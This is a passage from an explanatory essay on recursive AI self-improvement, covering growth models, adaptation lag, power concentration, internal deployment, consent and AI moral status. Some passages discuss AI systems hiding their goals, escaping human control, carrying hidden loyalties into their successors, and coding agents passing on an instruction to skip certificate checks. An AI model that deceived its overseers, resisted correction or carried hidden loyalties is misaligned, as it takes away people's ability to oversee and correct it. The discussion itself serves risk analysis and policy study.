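The practical case for understanding is stronger and does not depend on settling these questions. A person with a working off switch has little control over an AI system if they do not know when to use the switch, because they can only leave the system running on trust or stop it at random.

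## Whether improvement would outrun correction

Correcting an AI system takes time because people have to notice an error, work out what caused it and undo it. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve weeks to do all three. If it trains one new model a year, it can usually correct a flaw before the flawed model helps to build the next one. If it trains a new model every four weeks, the flaw may have reached three more generations by the time the correction is ready, and the laboratory then has to inspect all of them and the data they produced.

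Adaptation lag is the gap between the pace of AI progress and the pace at which people and institutions can understand it and respond. A government that needs two years to pass a law on AI will always be regulating the systems of two years ago. If AI progress became ten times faster and lawmaking did not, those two years would contain as much progress as twenty years do now. Some of these delays are hard to shorten. Anthropic points out that extra intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

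Speed would matter less if corrections accelerated as much as mistakes did. Ord expects they would not, because RSI would probably speed up the development of new abilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's response. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a change in the labour market may harm workers more if it happens quickly than if it takes many years. The seriousness of these concerns depends on how fast AI would improve, which economists have tried to estimate.

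### A simple growth model

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures the balance between these two effects with a single number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" means everything except the chips, including a model's design, training methods and data. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much intellectual work out of the same chips.

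If S is the level of software and R is cumulative research, then

S = Rʳ

and on fixed hardware, with AI doing all the research,

dR/dt = kS

where k is a constant. To double S, the total R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. But the researchers are now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

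| r | First three doublings (months) | Software level after three years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 68 times the start | Infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 8 times | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 4 times | Growth continues, but each doubling takes twice as long |

Diminishing returns are present in every row. Even when r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the workforce has grown by 100%. An explosion requires only that research does not get harder as fast as the researchers get better. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different exponent. The threshold is 1 in both cases.)

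### Where the model breaks down

Nobody takes the infinity in the first row literally. Ord treats it as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before that date. The model could still describe the earlier years well, much as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

One omission is that r cannot stay constant forever. Forethought accepts that software running on a fixed set of chips can only improve so far, and that r would fall to zero as software approached that limit. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, but they need not be the cleverest possible.

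Ord identifies a subtler problem. The equations assume that every improvement starts helping with research immediately, but a better training method does nothing for research until somebody has trained a model with it. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. If Tₙ is the length of the nth loop and ΔAₙ is the ability it adds, then ability can reach infinity by a finite date only if

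T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the first loop of self-improvement takes a year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into two years. But if the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time grows without limit, however much each loop improves the system.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Redesigning the code around a model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. The two positions are closer than they look, since Eth and Davidson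 do not expect training times to reach zero, and Ord allows that they could fall a long way.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but does little to prevent adaptation lag. If each loop took two months and doubled the system's ability, ability would still grow 64-fold in a year. Ord thinks it plausible that AI would shorten the loops until they reached a minimum, after which progress would continue at a fast but steady rate and finally level off.

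### The case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that progress would speed up sharply as soon as AI could do all of AI research, whatever happened later. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that it might double every month or two once AI did the research. They acknowledge that the first such systems might think very slowly. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Further gains in efficiency would then reduce the computing power each copy needed.

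Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r, which researchers can estimate by comparing past software improvements with the growth of the research behind them. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, made a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

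Eth and Davidson first raise these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, either of which might double r. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and the question is what would happen if it stopped growing.

The ends of that final range are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the estimate is compatible with an explosion or with doublings that take longer and longer. The adjustments also rest mostly on judgement, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, which seems about as much as the data can support.

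Their argument is stronger as a warning about speed than as a prediction of an explosion. Suppose r is 0.7, so progress slows down, but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in less than a year, at a time when AI was already good enough to replace its own developers. Ord similarly points out that if RSI made progress a constant ten times faster, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

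*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to an economy with several kinds of research. Advances in one field can help another, and extra economic output can pay for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This strengthens the case by showing that the acceleration need not come from software alone. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when it will happen. It also uses the kind of growth model that Ord criticises for leaving out generation times, so the six-year figure is best read as a sign that growth could become very fast.

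### Precedents for slower progress

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that self-improving systems already exist and do not improve at a runaway pace. His main example is science. Scientists invent computers and instruments that help them do more science, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet Chollet thinks science advances at a roughly steady rate because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the extra effort.

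Science is a useful precedent because it exists, while a fully automated AI laboratory is hypothetical. But a better microscope does not create more biologists, and training a new one takes more than twenty years. In an automated laboratory, better software would immediately let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Chollet's example shows that useful tools are not enough for an intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker evidence about a loop in which the AI being improved also does the research.

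The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually end rapid growth. Computer chips are the usual example of ideas becoming harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

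The growth model shows why this objection is not decisive. Over those four decades, research effort on chips doubled about four times while density doubled about twenty times, which would make r about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates for the cost of computing, about 7 historically and 5 for recent AI chips, though they warn that these may be somewhat too high. People did the research, and their numbers grew slowly, so chip progress was not explosive. The history shows that ideas get harder to find, but explosive improvement depends on how quickly that happens compared with the growth of an automated workforce.

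Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength. Ord shows that this depends on the scale. The standard chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so steady gains in Elo amount to exponential gains in those odds. There may be no fact about which scale is right for intelligence. That would be a problem both for Thorstad's argument and for the claim that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially.

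### Chips, experiments and parallel work

A more specific objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

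Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and learn from small experiments instead of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale of computing. On fixed hardware there would be no new scale, and discoveries might become much harder to find.

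Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until more chips arrive. There is some evidence that past algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, as this equation implies. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for any other kind. Researchers have also tried to measure how well extra labour can substitute for extra experiments, with inconclusive results.

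Even with unlimited chips, research may not divide neatly among a million workers. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and workers who cannot keep track of one another will duplicate effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this as an objection to inferring an explosion from historical growth rates. Ord sets out a standard economic equation that shows why it matters:

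dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less if they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With β at 0.5, there is an explosion if λ is 0.7, but not if crowding reduces λ to 0.4.

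Historical data may give too high a value for λ, because research teams grew only a few times larger over several years, whereas automation could multiply them by thousands almost at once. However, efficiency gains can also go toward running each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them, which avoids some of the crowding. These objections seem more likely to delay and weaken an explosion than to prevent rapid progress.

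### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present AI systems already improve research enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × extra ability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume the same gain in algorithmic efficiency would add as many points. The condition then holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 is about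 0.15).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one had found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

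Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger. The fourfold estimate is almost certainly too high, which makes it more likely that they are right about the loop's current strength. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. The estimate also covers human tasks, and research needs more than labour.

Other uncertainties weaken the conclusion. The 9% is an average, and the gains probably came late. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the later points would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average.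 But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on each input to research, and the companies' own estimates of productivity are unreliable. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for ruling out an explosion.

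AI's abilities might also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could improve extremely quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. This would limit the effect on most people's lives for a time. It would be less reassuring for safety, because AI could quickly get better at breaking into computers, which is partly a programming problem, while its judgement about risk, which is hard to check automatically, improved slowly.

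### Evidence of acceleration so far

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. It is consistent with the conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because a useful tool can double the pace of research once and then have no further effect, and a weak loop can speed up progress for as long as companies keep adding people and chips. An explosion would require one doubling of the pace to help cause the next.

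Anthropic's evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. It reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months, where it used to double every seven. Its examples are a model that managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, one that managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and one that managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. But in these examples the length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that the pace was still increasing.

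Ord adds that task length could become infinite without AI becoming superintelligent, or even as capable as a person in every respect. Task length is similar to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing at the tasks in the test. The machine might still be unable to learn new skills efficiently or have an original idea.

He also warns against reading too much into a short series of measurements. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity by a finite date, even though the early figures might suggest it would. Whether an explosion continues depends on what happens at levels of ability that nobody has yet reached. A company can learn from measurements that the lag is growing, but not how much time it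 has left.

Forecasters disagreed even before the latest figures. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it an 8% chance.

### Anthropic's three futures

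*When AI builds itself* describes three ways in which the present trends could continue:

1. *Progress stalls.* Larger models stop bringing much improvement, research judgement proves impossible to train, or chips and electricity run short. Existing AI spreads through the economy.
2. *Efficiency gains compound.* AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more.
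3. *AI builds its own successors.* Computing power and the discovery of better algorithms set the pace of AI development, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

Anthropic considers the first future unlikely because all the abilities it measures are still improving. On its most open-ended programming tasks, for example, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the second future and considers the third plausible.

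*RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, disagrees. It describes RSI in the strict sense as distant and probably dependent on several breakthroughs, and suggests that frightening scenarios are a good way to raise money. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the belief that its products will soon become enormously powerful. That is a reason to check its evidence rather than dismiss it, and METR's assessment supports the claim that progress has accelerated. The disagreement about breakthroughs is harder to settle. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. That makes the second future credible even if AI never has a great idea. The third requires AI to choose research problems well, and there is much less evidence that it can.

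Adaptation lag appears in all three futures, including the one in which AI stops improving. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software, faster than the software's maintainers could repair them. If AI had stopped improving that day, the repairs would still have taken years, but the list of flaws would eventually have stopped growing. In the second and third futures, a better model might find even more flaws before the maintainers had finished.

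### Which concerns survive gradual progress

Gradual progress would remove much of the concern about speed. Society could learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems before anyone built more dangerous ones, and legislators might finish a law while the systems it covered were still in use. Gradual progress would also weaken the argument that people will lose control of AI, since one premise is that a system becomes capable enough to escape human control before people can stop it.

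Drift would remain even if progress were slower, because it depends more on the number of updates than on how long they take. A hundred updates put a safety property at the same risk whether they take ten weeks or ten years. Slower progress gives people more time to discover that the property has been lost, but this helps only if they look for the loss and have a test that can detect it.

The concern about understanding would shrink but not disappear, because some ideas may be too difficult for people to learn at any speed. Misuse would also remain a concern.

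A system could also hide its real goals during slow progress. Researchers would have more chances to catch it, but people would also have more time to become dependent on it. It is much harder for a company to switch off a model that has run its payroll, security and research for ten years than one it adopted last month, especially if the employees who used to do that work have left.

Gradual change also makes it harder to decide when to object, because a series of small steps may never alarm people the way a sudden jump in ability would. Suppose a laboratory reads all the code its AI writes, then reads one percentage point less each month because nothing has gone wrong. No single reduction would look reckless, but after five years the laboratory would be reading only 40% of the code.

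## Power, consent and the moral standing of the systems

Even if a company solved every problem described so far and its self-improving system did exactly what the company wanted, people outside the company would still have reasons to object. The company could use the system to dominate them, it would have risked their lives without their consent, and it might be mistreating the system. Better alignment could make domination a more serious worry, because somebody who wants to seize power would find an obedient system more useful than an unreliable one.

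### How a small lead could grow

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger view, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever automates AI research first, even by a little, can make their lead insurmountable and then dominate the rest of the world.

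Whether a lead grows depends on the shape of the growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an example in which two economies follow the same curve, e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. If both grew at an ordinary exponential rate, eᵗ, the ratio would stay at about 2.7 forever.

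The growth model in the previous section gives a similar result for AI software. Suppose that two laboratories follow the same path but one is a year ahead, so its software is twice as good. The leader's advantage then depends on r, the measure of how much research improves software:

| r | Advantage now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2.9 times | 12 times |
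| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

A lead therefore grows in proportion only if progress keeps accelerating. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, which would favour the leader, though they call the uncertainty substantial. Chan and Winter's co-authors include scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

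Even if r is not above 1, a leader could turn a temporary advantage in AI into a lasting one in another area. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulations in its own favour. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

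These calculations assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other researchers make the same discoveries independently. Three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted for such reasons that a laboratory could keep its advantage. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress sped up and leaks did not, the same four months would leave the follower much further behind in capability.

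*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models laboratories that improve their own AI and exchange little with one another. In the model, the laboratories' abilities diverge gradually as small differences accumulate over many cycles. The parameters are illustrative, so the model cannot show how long divergence would take. Gradual divergence would give other people time to respond if they could see it happening.

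### Fewer people who could refuse

Seizing power normally requires many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator depends on supporters who can desert. An army and civil service of AI systems that followed every order would remove this check.

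Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe several ways in which a small group could exploit this. The head of a state or company could make AI systems loyal to that leader instead of to the law. An insider could give a system a loyalty hidden from its other users. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is unusually good at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. Hidden loyalties are especially worrying under RSI, since a system that helps train its successors might pass the loyalty on, much as coding agents passed on the instruction to skip certificate checks.

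The same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside an AI company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves a company with very few researchers, a handful of people may decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities. Suppose each employee who knows about a reckless project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 employees know, somebody will almost certainly report it, but with only ten the chance is just under 10%.

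Employees do not decide independently, because they share an employer and often own its stock. A company can also restrict a secret project to ten people today. Ten people cannot yet do the work of a thousand, but they could with enough automated researchers.

If developers trained AI systems to refuse illegal orders, the systems might take the place of the people who would otherwise have objected. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI to follow the law, and could tell the public how their own systems are supposed to behave. This might work better than relying on employees, who may obey for fear of losing their jobs. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusals from every copy at once, whereas a general has to win over soldiers in much smaller groups.

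### Models kept inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, covering any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition is more useful here because a company could sell a model to the public and still give its own staff a version with fewer restrictions.

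Internal use of a model does not have to be secret. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely within the company before release, but it also published detailed test results for the model. Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic for this information.

Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers pointed out that chips serving customers cannot also do research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. On those figures, a company would benefit from renting out the computing instead only if customers would pay more than $1 million for it.

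Commercial pressure also works against secrecy, as researchers said in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because laboratories need to raise some $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep selling AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to sell their best AI, because they can train a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs and sell that instead.

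Governments might step in if a company kept a very powerful AI system to itself. In seven interviews, researchers expected some kind of intervention, and one said that "the FBI would raid them". But a government would first have to know about the system. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal models a company must disclose.

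Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment. The larger problem may be a lack of information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. It adds that a one-off inspection may soon be out of date, because a company can change an internal model at any time without a formal release.

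Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose, among other things, how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They acknowledge that some disclosures could reveal trade secrets or encourage competitors to automate faster, so companies could give the sensitive details only to regulators and auditors. That seems a reasonable compromise, although the public would have to trust the regulators.

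State intervention has a more basic weakness as a safeguard against concentrated power, because a government that took over the leading laboratory would have the best AI as well as the police and the army. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. They suggest giving citizens and civil society AI tools good enough to detect and contest such abuses. Intervention is much more reassuring in a country where courts, legislators and journalists can still stop the government.

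### Imposing a risk without consent

A driver who races through a crowded town has wronged the people there even if nobody gets hurt. The argument from consent makes a similar complaint about RSI, and it applies even to developers with good intentions and good luck:

1. Developing RSI exposes nearly everyone to a risk of grave and irreversible harm.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk unless they consent or there is a sufficient justification for doing so without their consent.
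3. Most people have not consented, either directly or through institutions entitled to decide for them.
4. The developers do not have a sufficient justification.
5. It is therefore wrong for them to go ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first premise with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. These were guesses, and they were about advanced AI in general. But even a much smaller chance of such a large harm would be grave.

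The second premise needs its exception, because without it the argument would prohibit much of ordinary life. People who live under a flight path have not individually agreed to the risk of a crash, and it would be absurd to ground every aeroplane until they did. However, they can fly too, airlines have to pay for the damage they cause, and a regulator independent of the airlines decides which aircraft are fit to fly. A nuclear power station is a closer comparison, since an accident could harm people far away who never used its electricity, and governments require a licence before anybody starts the reactor.

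Even if the risk to each person from RSI were just as small, the deaths would all happen at once. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which gives an expected death toll of 800,000. An American has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a road accident in any given year, and most Americans accept it. But road deaths happen separately, and the survivors can compensate families and build safer roads. The AI project would probably kill nobody, but if it failed, no one would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

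Ordinary risks are therefore a good reason not to require everyone's individual consent, but they do little to justify letting developers decide alone. Stix and colleagues studied how governments regulate other hazardous research and development, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides because harm from these can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. They found recurring requirements to assess risks, share safety-critical information and limit access within the organisation. Such rules apply to a laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus even if it has not released it.

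Developers could challenge the fourth premise by arguing that waiting also harms people. A patient who dies of a disease that faster research would have cured did not consent to the delay. Many people think creating a new danger is morally different from failing to cure a disease, and would not let a surgeon risk a bystander's life to save a patient. But a government that bans RSI prevents others from finding a cure, which is more than failing to find one itself. No available choice has everyone's consent. Still, a society that decides to wait can change its mind next year, while one that has lost control of AI may not be able to. This favours waiting for a while if the delay is likely to make RSI safer, even though some patients may die because of it.

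It is also hard to say whose consent would be enough. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the project. A majority of American voters could authorise American companies, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. An agreement among governments would include some governments that do not represent their citizens. Future generations have a great deal to lose and cannot vote. People can hardly give informed consent to a risk when experts disagree widely about its size.

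Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could make "broader stakeholder input" a condition of further development. Input is much weaker than consent, since a developer can hear objections and proceed anyway. A public body with the power to refuse further development would come closer to consent, especially if it had to consider people in other countries.

The argument from consent is strongest against secret projects, because neither the public nor its representatives can consent to something they have never heard of. It also has force against letting companies judge a risk that they profit from and other people bear, but it fails as a demand for everyone's permission.

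### A say in the future

In six of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers worried that people would lose their jobs or their relevance. A professor said of AI researchers under RSI, "You become irrelevant." If that happened to most workers, many would lose a source of purpose as well as an income. Some would find purpose elsewhere. People still enjoy chess although computers have long played it better, and many already care more about their families than their jobs. Finding another source of purpose would be harder for people who value their work because others need it.

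Losing influence may be the more serious problem. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fight, and governments need the taxes people pay on their earnings. If AI did most of this work, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if it still held elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most income might go to the owners of capital and land, leaving other people unable to work their way up. Pensioners in many democracies have considerable political influence without having jobs, which is encouraging, but their governments still need the cooperation of people who work.

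People could also lose their say permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse use *value lock-in* to mean a group entrenching its values so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Regimes usually change partly because their supporters die or lose faith, but a future regime could store a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Other possible forms of lock-in are treaties that AI systems enforce even after both sides regret signing them, and brain technology that lets parents make their children's religious beliefs permanent.

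Such a regime could avoid drift from updates by using a frozen copy of its AI. But the copy would not improve, and rivals whose AI kept improving would overtake the regime. Permanent lock-in of this kind therefore seems likely only if the regime has no serious rivals, which is one more reason to worry about a single country or company getting far ahead.

Some lasting commitments would be good, such as a permanent ban on engineered plagues, but people might make lasting commitments too early or too hastily. If the people of 1800 had fixed their values permanently, slavery would still be legal in much of the world and women could vote almost nowhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24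 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

Most of the technology needed for lock-in does not exist, and forecasts that a regime will last forever have a poor record. But early choices can persist without that technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that decisions made early in the internet's history still shape it today, and few of the people who made them expected to set rules for billions of users.

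### What people might owe the systems

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests in this sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that there are no agreed criteria for consciousness even in living things, so people may build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether those systems can feel anything. Everything that follows therefore depends on whether AI systems have moral status. It would also apply to systems people built slowly by hand, but RSI would produce many more versions and leave less time to think about them.

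A model's own statements are poor evidence of whether it has feelings or what it prefers. Companies that sell AI companions have a reason to make them seem to have feelings, while those that sell AI workers have a reason to train them to deny having feelings or to say they prefer serving people. Training a model to deny having feelings makes its denials worthless as evidence.

If some versions did have interests, stopping an old one but keeping its weights and memories might be more like putting it to sleep than killing it, because somebody could start it again. Deleting the only copy would be much closer to killing it. Deleting one of a thousand identical copies might matter very little if what counts is that the same memories and character survive. But if each copy had separate experiences, a thousand suffering copies would be a thousand times as bad as one. Political rights would be even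 harder to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that giving every copy a vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

It may be unclear what counts as a version of a self-improving system. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a long line of agents, but they all ran on the same language model. If anything in that system had interests, which is very doubtful, it could have been the one model or each of the agents built around it.

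Protecting an AI system from unwanted changes can conflict with safety. Forcibly rewriting an adult human's values would be a serious wrong, yet corrigibility requires a system to let people rewrite its goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that concern for AI welfare could rule out some methods of alignment and control, and that giving AI systems more freedom could make it easier for them to take over. But they suggest that systems that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people.

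A developer might try to avoid the conflict by designing a successor that wants to serve and is happy to be corrected. It is hard to argue that this harms the successor, because it has what it wants, and with different preferences it would arguably have been a different being. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI systems designed for maximum productivity to factory-farmed chickens, bred to grow about four times as fast as chickens did in the 1950s. But the chickens suffer and a contented successor would not, so the comparison is weakest for the kind of system a careful developer would try to build.

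The better objection concerns respect. Most people would condemn someone who drugged a baby so that it grew up longing to be a servant, however happy it became. That may be because the drug takes away other lives the child could have led, whereas a successor designed to serve might never have had other lives open to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that intuitions about humans and animals could badly mislead people about AI, and the intuition about the baby may be an example. RSI complicates the objection further, because another AI may have chosen the successor's preferences, or they may have drifted until they were ones nobody chose. The people who started the process would still be responsible for letting that happen.

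With so much uncertainty, the easiest precautions to defend are those worth taking even if no AI system can feel anything. One is to keep old versions instead of deleting them, which protects any interests they might have and also lets developers check how far a successor has drifted and go back if necessary.

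## The benefits and how researchers weigh them against the risks

Supporters of recursive self-improvement hope that it will produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that superintelligence will cure diseases and end poverty. If they are right, stopping or slowing the process will mean that some people die whom superintelligence would have saved. Whether the benefits justify the risks depends on the size of each, and on how many of the benefits people could get without recursive self-improvement.

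### Which benefits need RSI

Clune, a computer scientist who recently co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create great abundance without further damaging ecosystems, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines medicine that regrows neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and restores old people to youthful health. He adds that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

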